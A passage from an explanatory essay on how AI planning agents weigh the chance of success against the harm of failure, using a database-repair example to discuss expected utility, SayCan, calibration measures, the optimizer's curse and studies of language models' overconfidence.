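The GUBS scores use u(C) = e^(−0.01C) and K = 2. A planner with an 80% threshold that tries short plans first accepts the standard method. A MAXPROB planner and the lexicographic rule both choose the exhaustive method, which takes 80 hours longer than the thorough method and is one percentage point more likely to succeed. The quick method ranks first with a penalty of 10, and the thorough method ranks first under GUBS, but these two results depend on the settings. The thorough method would also rank first with a penalty of 200, and the standard method would rank first under GUBS with K = 1.

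Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a version of the river problem with a grid 5 squares wide and 100 long. With K equal to the range of *u*, the swimmer had more than a 96% chance of getting across at all three strengths of current. In the strongest current, GUBS gave the swimmer a lower chance of crossing than the penalty method did for the same expected cost. The gap narrowed when they made *u* less steep.

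Under GUBS, the best next action also depends on how much the agent has already spent. With the curve in the example, the first 100 hours lower *u* by 0.63 and the next 100 by only 0.23. An agent that had already spent 320 hours would therefore choose the exhaustive method, which it would have rejected at the start. This follows from assuming that each extra hour matters less than the one before, although it looks like the sunk-cost fallacy. The dependence on past spending also makes planning harder, because the planner has to keep track of the running cost. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* describes this dependence as undesirable. Crispino, Freire and Delgado use simulated runs to estimate the value of actions under GUBS in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*.

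GUBS has a more serious problem when failure does harm. Let *u* run from 1 at no cost down to 0, and suppose that destroying the database's records is so costly that *u* falls to 0, while a failed repair of the copy costs nothing. A then scores 0.9(K + 1) and B scores 0.5(K + 1) + 0.5, so A is ahead whenever K is above 0.25. But K has to be above 1 for the goal to take priority over cost. A planner that gives the goal this priority will therefore always overwrite the original, because no loss can count for more than reaching the goal, even though the loss in the database example is five times the gain.

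### Maximizing expected utility

A planner can avoid these problems if its designer gives a value to every final state, including the bad ones. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 2013) describes a robot that must get into a laboratory, perhaps after finding a key. It earns 1,000 points for getting in, loses 1,000 if it falls down the stairs, and keeps what remains of an initial 200 points of resources. Each time it passes the stairs, it has a 10% chance of falling.

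From one of the rooms, the direct route to the laboratory door costs 50 points and passes the stairs, while a longer, safe route costs 70. If the robot is sure to get in once it reaches the door, the direct route is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = 750 points and the long one is worth 1,000 − 70 = 930, so the robot should take the long route. Poole's sample plan, which illustrates the notation, also passes the stairs on its first leg. The safe route there would cost 90 points more but avoid a 10% chance of ending up about 1,900 points worse off, so the planner should normally prefer it.

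In Poole's framework, the robot can attempt any action at any time, because it may be confident enough to try even when it doesn't know whether the conditions for success hold. This is close to Pollock's idea of evaluating attempts. *Utility-Directed Planning* adds credit for reaching part of a goal and for meeting deadlines whose value fades gradually.

The planner still chooses badly if its utility function leaves something out. Poole's robot loses 1,000 points for a fall, but none for landing on somebody. Other planners use much narrower measures. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) describes UPOM, which simulates different ways of carrying out a task and recommends one, aiming to maximize either efficiency (the reciprocal of cost) or the proportion of attempts that succeed. Neither measure distinguishes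 a harmless failure from a harmful one unless the designer includes the harm in the cost.

Pearl's *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) uses orders of magnitude because exact values may be hard to get. Each outcome has one rank for how good or bad it is and another for how surprising it would be. The planner subtracts the surprise rank from the value rank, then compares the best prospect with the worst. If each rank stands for a factor of ten, the gain of 100 and the loss of 500 both have a value rank of 2. Success at either repair is unsurprising, and A's 10% chance of failure has a surprise rank of 1. A scores 2 − (2 − 1) = 1 and B scores 2, so B is better.

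This method needs only rough estimates, but it misses differences that matter. If A worked 95% of the time, its expected value would be 70, compared with B's 50, but A's rank would stay about the same, so the planner would still choose B. When an action carries a serious possibility of both disaster and great success, the ranks don't determine whether it is a good choice. Pearl suggests treating such actions as bad, though he accepts that other attitudes are legitimate.

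### Planning under a limit on risk

Some planners keep harm separate from value and put a limit on it. Freire and Delgado summarize a method by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), who define risk as the probability of entering an undesirable or dangerous state. Geibel and Wysotzki's planner maximizes value while keeping risk below a limit the user sets. The algorithm learns by combining value and risk into a weighted score.

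For the database, such a score could be the expected gain minus a weight, *w*, times the chance of destroying the records. A scores 90 − 0.1*w* and B scores 50, so the planner ranks B higher when *w* is above 400. The weight has the same role in this score as the value of the loss has in expected value, and the two measures are equal when *w* is 500.

A planner that treats the limit as fixed behaves differently, because it ignores risk below the limit. If it maximizes the chance of success and may take up to a 10% risk of losing the records, it repairs in place. If the limit is 5% and it has only one attempt, it could toss a coin and repair in place on heads or on a copy on tails. Averaged over the toss, the chance of success is 70% and the chance of losing the records is exactly 5%. The coin toss probably wouldn't reassure the owner, and it is worth 45 points, less than using the copy.

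The planner must also identify dangerous states. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) solves the MAXPROB problem to find dead ends, which are states from which even the best plan has no chance of reaching the goal. It then minimizes the chance of reaching the goal to find "attention states", from which at least one plan is certain to fail. But a plan can fail to reach the goal without doing harm, so a list of such states would include many in which nothing bad has happened.

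A limit can also apply to cost. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2014), whose work Freire and Delgado also describe, maximize the chance that total cost stays within a budget. Their agent can take bigger risks while it has spent little, but must take smaller ones as it nears the limit.

### SayCan

In 2022, researchers at Google combined a language model with estimates of what a robot could do. Asked to help with a spilled drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the robot doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave their robot a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and had their system, SayCan, score each one by

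score = P(the skill is a useful next step | the instruction) × P(the skill succeeds | the current state)

The language model supplies the usefulness probability. The other factor comes from a value function, which estimates the reward the robot can expect from using the skill. Ahn and colleagues trained it with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward equals the chance of success. For "pick up the apple", this value is high when an apple is in view and low when the robot is crossing an empty room. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two factors, adds it to the text that the language model reads, and repeats this until "done" has the highest product.

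Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that took ten or more steps. Three people judged each plan and each performance, which counted as a success if at least two of them agreed. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, the system chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried out the instruction 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

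Without the value function, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The difference was largest for instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, where the value function raised the share from 18% to 64%. Ahn and colleagues write that connecting the language model to the robot's abilities nearly doubled performance, but the gain in correct plans across the whole test was smaller. They traced 65% of the errors to the language model, which often stopped long tasks too early, and 35% to the estimates of success.

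Ahn and colleagues derive the product as the chance that a skill will make progress on the instruction. They assume that a skill that fails makes no progress, so the product has no term for harm, and failure counts as zero, the same as doing nothing. This is reasonable if the robot's hand misses a sponge. But a robot that drops a glass also gets a reward of 0, so the value function cannot learn that dropping the glass is worse.

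If the language model rated the two database repairs as equally useful, the product would favour A by 0.9 to 0.5. The planner would choose B only if the model rated it more than 1.8 times as useful as A. It might, since people often write about the importance of backups. But that threshold would be the same whether failure would lose 500 points or 5,000, so the planner would depend on the model's ratings to reflect the difference accurately.

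The robot also chooses the highest-scoring skill even when that score is low. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, the robot planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only 33% of them. In a kitchen, a failed attempt usually does little harm. The basic version also receives no information about whether a skill worked, though they describe an extension that uses success detectors or human feedback.

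### SayCanPay

Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, observed that SayCan looks for the best next step without asking whether it leads efficiently to the goal. They added a third factor:

score = Say × Can × Pay

In SayCanPay, "Say" is the language model's probability for an action, "Can" estimates whether the conditions for the action hold, and "Pay" estimates its long-term payoff. In a simple grid world, picking up a red key and picking up a green ball may be equally feasible, but Pay is higher for the ball because it leads to a better plan. The system can also keep several partial plans, extend each with new actions, and retain those with the highest scores. It plans the whole sequence before acting, whereas SayCan chooses each step as it goes. Hazra and colleagues report that SayCanPay outperformed other language-model planners.

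The payoff here mainly reflects the length of the plan. It doesn't measure how much the user values the result or how much harm a failure would do. Repairing the database in place takes one step, while the safer method takes three, because the agent has to copy the database, repair the copy and replace the original. A preference for short plans therefore favors repairing in place.

Hazra and colleagues use plans from an expert planner to train the model that produces the Can score. The model learns to pick the correct action from a small set that includes actions from the wrong moment in the same plan. This teaches it to rank actions, but a score of 0.9 need not mean that the action works nine times out of ten. Every expert plan in the training data succeeds, so the data contain no examples of what happens when an action goes wrong.

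### Adding harm to the score

Multiplying non-negative scores can't show that an action is worse than doing nothing, because the result is never below zero. A designer could try to fix this by changing SayCan's rewards. If the reward for destroying the records were −5 instead of 0, A's value would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and B's would be 0.5. With equal usefulness ratings, the planner would now choose the copy.

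But multiplying by usefulness can rank actions wrongly when values are negative. Suppose A works only 80% of the time, so its value is −0.2. If the language model gives it a usefulness of 0.9, its score is −0.18. A pointless action that is just as likely to destroy the records also has a value of −0.2, but with a usefulness of 0.01 it scores −0.002, so the planner ranks it above the repair.

Usefulness should reduce only the gain, because an action can do harm whether or not it was relevant to the task. With *u* for usefulness, *p* for the chance of success, G for the gain and L for the loss from failure, a better score is

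*u* × *p* × G − (1 − *p*) × L

With G at 1 and L at 5, the repair now scores −0.28 and the pointless action −0.99, so doing nothing ranks highest with a score of zero. Calculating these scores requires a separate estimate of L, which neither SayCan nor SayCanPay produces. Developers can also train caution into the language model itself, as with the 2026 fine-tuning method that lets one model run at different CVaR levels. That may change which action the model picks, but it doesn't by itself produce an estimate of the harm that people could check.

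## How do errors in probability estimates change the ranking of actions?

An agent that correctly values success and failure can still choose the wrong repair if its probability estimates are wrong. If it thinks that repairing in place (A) works 95% of the time instead of 90%, and that repairing a copy (B) works 55% of the time instead of 50%, it values A at 70 points and B at 55. It therefore chooses A and overwrites the original, although the true values are 40 for A and 50 for B. Both estimates are five percentage points too high, but the error adds 30 points to A and only five to B.

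### How far an error moves expected value

An action with a chance of success *p*, a gain G and a loss L is worth

*p*G − (1 − *p*)L = *p*(G + L) − L

If the agent overestimates *p* by an amount *e*, it overestimates the expected value by

*e*(G + L)

We can call G + L, the difference in value between success and failure, the action's stakes. The stakes are 600 points for A and 100 for B, so each percentage point of error in the probability of success changes A's expected value by six points and B's by one. This larger effect on A is also why the maxmin rule favours B when both probabilities are equally uncertain.

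| Error in both estimates | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points too low | 10 | 45 | B |
| None | 40 | 50 | B |
| 2 too high | 52 | 52 | Tie |
| 5 too high | 70 | 55 | A |
| 9 too high | 94 | 59 | A |

Overestimating two actions' chances of success by the same amount favours the action with more at stake. Here, overestimating both repairs by two percentage points is enough to make A look as good as B. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate, so overconfidence is also the more likely error if those models are typical. Underestimating both repairs equally makes B look better than A by a wider margin. This does harm only when there is no copy to work on, because an agent that underestimates A's chance of success by more than about 6.7 percentage points will then leave the database alone when it should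 repair it.

If the errors differ, the agent wrongly prefers A when

600 × (error for A) − 100 × (error for B) > 10

Overestimating A's chance of success by 1.7 percentage points is enough on its own to reverse the ranking, whereas the agent would have to underestimate B's by more than ten. Anyone with time to check only one of the two estimates should therefore check A's. Errors about the size of the loss matter less, because A would score as high as B only if the agent put the loss of the records at 400 points instead of 500.

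The wrong choice loses only ten points because the two repairs were nearly equal in value. An error can change a choice only if it is at least as large as the gap between the options. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) proves this for an agent that must either use a skill on a task or skip it, and that uses the skill when the estimated gain is above some threshold. If the agent decides wrongly, the threshold must lie between the estimated gain and the true one. The agent's regret, which is the value it gives up by deciding wrongly, is therefore never larger than its error. Suppose an in-place repair works 80% of the time on a badly damaged database, but the agent thinks it works 90% of the time. The agent values the repair at 40 points when its true value is −20, an error of 60 points, and loses 20 by going ahead.

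### When miscalibration is harmless

Suppose the agent has two tools for repairing a copy. One works 50% of the time and the other 30%, but the agent estimates 90% and 80%. Both estimates are much too high, yet it still picks the better tool. When two actions have the same gain and the same loss, the one more likely to succeed has the higher expected value, so errors don't change the choice between them if they keep the probabilities in the right order. The agent is also right to use the tool rather than do nothing, because a failed repair on a copy loses nothing.

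An agent can rank risky actions correctly against each other and still wrongly prefer them to doing nothing. For example, it might estimate success rates of 95% and 90% for two in-place repair scripts whose true rates are 80% and 75%. It picks the better script and expects to gain 70 points. But both scripts fall short of the 83% success rate that makes an in-place repair worth attempting, and the one it picked has an expected value of −20 points.

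When there is time for both repairs, the agent should still make the free attempt on the copy first, however wrong its estimates are. The estimates matter if that attempt fails. If the failure means that an in-place repair would work only 80% of the time, overestimating that chance by less than four percentage points is enough to make the agent carry on when it should stop.

### What the usual measures leave out

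The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). We group the predictions by the probability stated, find the gap in each group between that probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over the groups of (share of predictions) × |stated probability − observed frequency|

The agent described earlier gave a hundred simple repairs a 95% chance of success and a hundred complicated ones an 85% chance, but 70 of the simple repairs and 40 of the complicated ones worked. The gaps are 25 and 45 percentage points, so its ECE is 0.35. The agent that gave all two hundred repairs a 55% chance has an ECE of zero, even though its estimates can't help it choose between them.

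Probability estimates can have a large expected calibration error (ECE) without making decisions worse. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a weather forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the rest. It rains on 20% of the first group of days and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.2. Somebody who takes an umbrella whenever rain is at least 50% likely would do the same thing every day with corrected forecasts. Now suppose an agent makes the same errors about repairs that gain 100 points if they succeed and lose 200 if they fail, so that a repair is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 67%. The agent declines every repair it gives a 60% chance, although 80% of them would succeed and attempting them would gain an average of 40 points each.

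An agent with a small ECE can still lose many points, because ECE gives every prediction the same weight regardless of the stakes. For example, an agent might make 90 estimates about copies, all correct, and 10 about in-place repairs, which it puts at 95% when the true probability of success is 75%. Its ECE is only 0.02, but it expects to gain 70 points from each in-place repair and loses 50 on average. Another agent might be right about the 10 in-place repairs and 20 percentage points too optimistic about the 90 copies. Its ECE is 0.18, but it loses nothing if it uses its estimates only to decide whether to attempt each repair. ECE also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though only the overestimates lead to the wrong choice in the table above.

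An ECE of zero does not guarantee that an agent makes the best choices. Suppose again that an in-place repair always works on light damage and works 80% of the time on heavy damage, and that the two are equally common. An agent that estimates a 90% chance of success for every database is perfectly calibrated. It repairs them all and averages 40 points per database. If it could tell the two kinds of damage apart, it would repair only the lightly damaged databases and average 50 points across all of them.

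AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success had a higher estimate than a randomly picked failure, measures that ability, but it depends only on the order of the estimates. Adding five percentage points to every estimate, the error that made the agent choose A, therefore leaves AUROC unchanged. In an extreme case, an agent might assign 99% to every in-place repair that will work and 95% to every one that will fail. The agent would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but would still attempt all the repairs.

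AUROC can also be fairly high when the agent knows very little. If an agent states 90% for each of a hundred in-place repairs and 50% for each of a hundred copies, and both figures match the actual success rates, its AUROC is about 0.74. The agent gets this score by knowing only that in-place repair works more often than copying, and it cannot predict which databases either method will work on.

Both measures usually apply to single predictions, while an agent's plan may have many steps. Small errors compound when we multiply the steps' probabilities. If an in-place repair has ten independent steps that each work 99% of the time, the whole repair works about 90% of the time. An agent that estimates 99.5% for each step will estimate about 95% for the whole repair, so an error of half a percentage point per step raises the repair's estimated expected value by 28 points.

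Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of a plan with two steps whose success depends on the same coin flip. The plan works half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. In both cases, 50% is a perfectly calibrated estimate for each step, but the product is 25%. They also measured real runs by language-model agents and found that errors at different steps were linked.

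### How much calibration error can cost

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever their options and values. Swap regret is the most that a decision maker could have gained, in hindsight, by replacing every use of one action with another. For instance, an agent has swap regret if it would have done better to leave the database alone each time it chose to repair in place.

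For predictions that are only roughly calibrated, Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL). It is the largest average gain that anyone could get from having the predictions corrected, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The possible loss grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. The outcomes of an in-place repair span 600 points, so an ECE of 0.05 limits the average loss from trusting the predictions to 2 × 0.05 × 600 = 60 points per decision, however many actions are available. If the agent only has to decide whether to attempt the repair, its regret is at most the error in its probability estimate times the payoff range, so the limit falls to 0.05 × 600 = 30 points. For a repair whose outcomes span 100 points, that limit is 5 points. The lower bound on CDL means that miscalibrated predictions always cause a loss in some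 decision. The weather forecasts with an ECE of 0.2 cause no loss for the umbrella carrier, but there is another decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which they cause an average loss of at least 0.04.

These results concern predictions of one event, such as whether an in-place repair would work. Choosing between A and B requires predictions of two events, and whether the agent ranks the actions correctly depends on the error in its estimate of the difference between their expected values. In the opening example this error is 25 points, because the agent estimates that A is 15 points ahead when it is 10 points behind.

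Calibration decision loss is hard to measure from a record of past predictions. Bairaktari and colleagues imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities all lie between one-third and two-thirds and who never states the same number twice. Each number appears in the record once, beside an event that either happened or didn't. Someone looking back can find the ideal action for each number, so the measured regret will be substantial however long the record is. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit the regret of people who act on exact predictions and be near zero on large samples from a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

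Their solution is to change how people use the predictions. If the agent rounds its estimates, perhaps treating everything from 85% up to 90% as 85%, it will have many outcomes to compare with each number. Rounding is a drawback when the stakes are high, because a difference of five percentage points changes the expected value of an in-place repair by 30 points. ECE has a similar weakness in practice. Lin and colleagues note that its value depends on the number of groups and the boundaries between them, and that these choices can change which of two methods looks better calibrated.

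### Decision calibration

An agent that faces only a few kinds of decision may not need full calibration. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker condition called decision calibration. It applies to a chosen set of loss functions, each of which gives the loss from every combination of action and outcome. Predictions are decision-calibrated for the set if

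average loss calculated from the predictions = average loss in reality

for every loss function in the set and every way of acting that would be best under one of them. Anyone whose loss function is in the set can then act on the predictions as if they were true, and will not do better by acting on them as somebody else in the set would. They also know in advance how much they will lose on average.

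Suppose an owner has two hundred databases, and an in-place repair would fix each one 90% of the time. The agent estimates 95% for half of them and 85% for the rest, so it is not calibrated. Both estimates, like the true probability, are above the owner's threshold of 83%, so the agent correctly repairs every database. It expects 70 points from each database in the first half and 10 from each in the second. The average of 40 is correct, so for this owner the predictions are as good as calibrated ones.

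A second owner would lose 1,000 points if the records were destroyed. She should not allow any in-place repairs, because her threshold is about a 91% chance of success. If she trusts the agent's estimates, she will let it repair the databases where it estimates a 95% chance, expecting to gain an average of 45 points per repair but losing an average of 10. The predictions are decision-calibrated for the first owner alone, but not for a set that includes both owners.

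Full calibration is the special case in which the set contains every possible loss function. It is very hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, because the data needed can grow exponentially with their number. Zhao and colleagues instead cover all decisions with up to a fixed number of actions, which takes far less data. The guarantee still holds only on average. As they point out, a hospital could rely on it for its patients as a group but couldn't promise any one patient a low expected loss. Similarly, the agent's estimates could be too high for old databases and too low for new ones without violating the condition.

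One test of decision calibration used a model that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven conditions, with 500 random loss functions of three actions each. Adjusting the model's predictions towards decision calibration clearly narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses, but the actual losses fell only slightly. In this test, then, miscalibration distorted a decision maker's expected losses much more than its choice of action.

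*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that small departures from decision calibration cause only small swap regret, although the bound grows with the number of actions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) concludes that even decision makers who guard against the worst case can trust decision-calibrated forecasts as they could fully calibrated ones.

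### The optimizer's curse

An agent's estimate for the action it chooses can be too high on average even when none of its estimates is biased. Suppose it has three scripts for repairing in place, and each of them works 90% of the time. It tries to assess each script separately, and each estimate is equally likely to be 85% or 95%, so the estimates are right on average. The agent therefore values each script at either 10 or 70 points. It picks the script with the highest value, which is 70 unless all three estimates came out low, and that happens one time in eight. The average estimate for the script it picks is

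7/8 × 70 + 1/8 × 10 = 62.5

But every script is worth 40, so the agent overestimates the value of its choice by 22.5 points on average. The agent picks the script with the highest estimate, and that estimate is highest partly because it is too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, for decision analysts who rank investments by estimated value. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it would average about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

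The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 98% over the same range. The original paper had reported an overestimate of 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation because of a mistake in the simulation.

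The curse can also change which kind of action the agent chooses. Suppose the agent knows that repairing a copy is worth 50 points. If it has one script for repairing in place, it wrongly prefers that script half the time. With three such scripts, it wrongly prefers one of them seven times out of eight, and with ten it almost always does. Searching for more candidates makes the choice worse here because it gives the agent more chances to overestimate a dangerous method. The effect is much smaller for harmless methods. With the same errors in their probabilities, three scripts for repairing a copy would raise the highest estimate by only 3.75 points.

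Comparing a single action with doing nothing has a similar effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a change whose true effect is negative and as large as the typical error in measuring it. The measurement is unbiased overall, but when it shows an improvement, it is too high by about 1.5 times the typical error on average. If an in-place repair is worth −20 points and the typical error is 20, the agent goes ahead about one time in six, and its estimate in those cases is about 30 points too high.

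Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and the task. Hu and Tang also compared each run's final reported score with the accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the reported scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256, they were 1 to 5 points too high.

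### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a view of how good such options usually are. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *d*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true values and *d* is the standard deviation of the errors. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the correction moves it to the prior mean.

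The agent in the earlier example values A at 70 points and B at 55. If its probabilities are typically off by five percentage points, *d* is 30 for A and 5 for B. If repair methods in general are worth 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30, then *w* is 0.5 for A and 0.97 for B, and the corrected values are 45 and 54. B ranks above A again because A has more at stake, so the correction lowers its estimate much more.

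This result depends on the prior.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Corrected A | Corrected B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 54 | B |
| 50 | 30 | 60 | 55 | A |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 55 | A |

The agent cannot determine from the two estimates alone which row to use. It also needs a record of similar repairs, or other information about how much they vary.

If every option has the same prior and equally reliable estimates, the correction pulls every value toward the prior mean by the same proportion. The ranking doesn't change, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less from it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants accurate values or less regret.

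A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which the correction does change the choice. One box is labelled as holding 50 coins, and the label is off by at most one. Nine other boxes have much less reliable labels. The reader made each of these by taking the true number of coins, adding a random number from 1 to 20 and subtracting another. The highest of the nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the better choice.

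With the right prior, the correction works well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes 10,000 simulated experiments. Among those that passed a significance test, the raw estimates were too high, while the corrected ones were right on average. But an earlier paper with the same title (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially after selection. Nobody knows what prior to use when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood, and *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on charitable giving, argues that the curse is most worrying in those cases.

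Hu and Tang also got discouraging results. They used a prior from separate pilot runs to build a rule that accepts a new version only if its corrected gain is positive. Over whole runs, this rule did no better than keeping whichever version scored highest. This may be partly because their systems reuse the same questions in every round. A version that got a lucky score is hard to beat on those questions, so keeping the highest scorer is already a more cautious rule than it would otherwise be.

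### Doubt about a judgement of no risk

B's lead over A depends on the agent's judgement that working on a copy is risk-free, which could be wrong. For example, outsiders might be able to read the disk that holds the copy, and exposing the records would lose 500 points whether or not the repair works. If 5% of the actions that the agent judges risk-free have a hidden loss of this kind, B is worth 50 − 0.05 × 500 = 25 points, and A is the better choice. The break-even rate is 2%, because the expected loss is then 0.02 × 500 = 10 points, which equals B's original lead.

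The records might instead be lost only when the repair fails, as would happen if the "copy" is really a link to the original file. If 5% of cases have this flaw, B is worth 50 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 500 = 37.5, which is still less than A. The two actions are worth the same when the rate is 4%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for this kind of doubt. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability we should act on, we have to average over both possibilities:

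P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

When an agent judges an action to be risk-free, the first term is zero, so all the risk is in the second. If one in ten of the agent's judgements is flawed, and the action causes harm in half of those cases, the probability of harm is 5%.

Ord and colleagues considered much smaller probabilities, such as the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the world. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

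They also collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One estimate was that 0.1% to 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals gave the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. Judging whether a command can do harm is a different task, but these figures suggest that an error rate of 2% is plausible.

Doubt about an argument is not always a reason to think the risk is higher, because the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ord and colleagues accept this for probabilities in the middle of the range. B's 50% chance of success, for example, could be too low or too high. But a stated risk of zero can only be too low. They add that the correction hardly matters when the stated risk is already substantial, because it might only change 10% to 10.001%. It does matter when the doubts are as large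 as those in the database example. A fair comparison must also account for the possibility that the argument behind A's 90% is flawed.

Suppose the agent's reasoning about A fails as often as its judgement that B is risk-free, and that A works only half the time when that reasoning fails. With a 5% failure rate, A's chance of success falls to 88% and its value to 28 points, just above B's 25. The break-even failure rate rises from 2% to about 3.8%. A mistake that would cause the same loss under either method, such as working on the wrong database, lowers both values equally and doesn't change the ranking.

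An agent needs a long record to show that its supposedly risk-free actions do harm rarely enough. If 2% of them did harm, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 149 without a loss. A second, independent check can help sooner. If two such checks each miss 5% of the hidden losses, together they miss only 0.25%. Two checks by the same model, working from the same description of the situation, might well miss the same losses.

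## Do AI systems judge their chances accurately, and do they act on those judgements?

Language models usually overestimate their chances of success. On single questions, the best models' estimates are off by a few percentage points, but on long software tasks the error can exceed fifty points. It is harder to establish whether models act on their estimates, because an experimenter has to change the stakes and see whether the model's choices change too.

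### Estimates made before a task

To measure models' confidence before they attempted a programming task, Barkan and colleagues used problems from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 that each ask for one piece of Python code. They showed the model a problem, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The model wrote the code in a separate conversation, and the researchers checked it with the benchmark's tests.

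The models were Llama, GPT and Claude releases from 2024 and 2025, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All overestimated their success rates despite the warning. Among the Claude models, the overestimate shrank steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC, which measures how well estimates separate successes from failures, seemed to improve too. The Llama and GPT models had no such trend. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

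Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this test, because a model that can think before it replies could solve the problem first and report the result as a prediction. The figures therefore measure snap judgements, and a model allowed to think might do better.

Tasks that take many steps avoid this problem, because a model can't solve them before giving its estimate. In *Blind Spots* (2026), three newer models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions, before taking any action. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the overestimates were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but their success rates fell further.

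### Estimates during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for their multi-step experiment. In each task, an agent had to fix a reported fault in an existing software project. It could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and it estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than success at the task.

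One would expect the estimates to improve as the agent learned more about the task, and Barkan and colleagues expected this too. For most of the ten models and settings they tested, it didn't happen:

| Model | Estimates as the task went on |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Substantially less overconfident; better at telling success from failure |
| GPT-4.1, o1 | Still overconfident; better at telling success from failure |
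| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | Still overconfident; better at telling success from failure |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | Still overconfident; no steady improvement |
| Claude Sonnet models | More overconfident; better at first at telling success from failure, then worse than at the start |

GPT-4o was the weakest model at the tasks themselves. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first made their estimates more informative. But it also rose gradually on tasks they were failing, and by the late steps the difference had faded. For several of these models, some of the difference returned when they reviewed the finished work.

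In this experiment, the models with hidden reasoning turned on were no better than the others at predicting success, and in some cases they were worse. This makes it less likely that the overconfidence on the single-step tasks was due to reasoning being switched off, although those tasks were different.

### Estimates by a second agent

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a separate agent built on the same model estimate the chance of success. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a correct fix changes 107 lines in four files on average. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from around the end of 2025.

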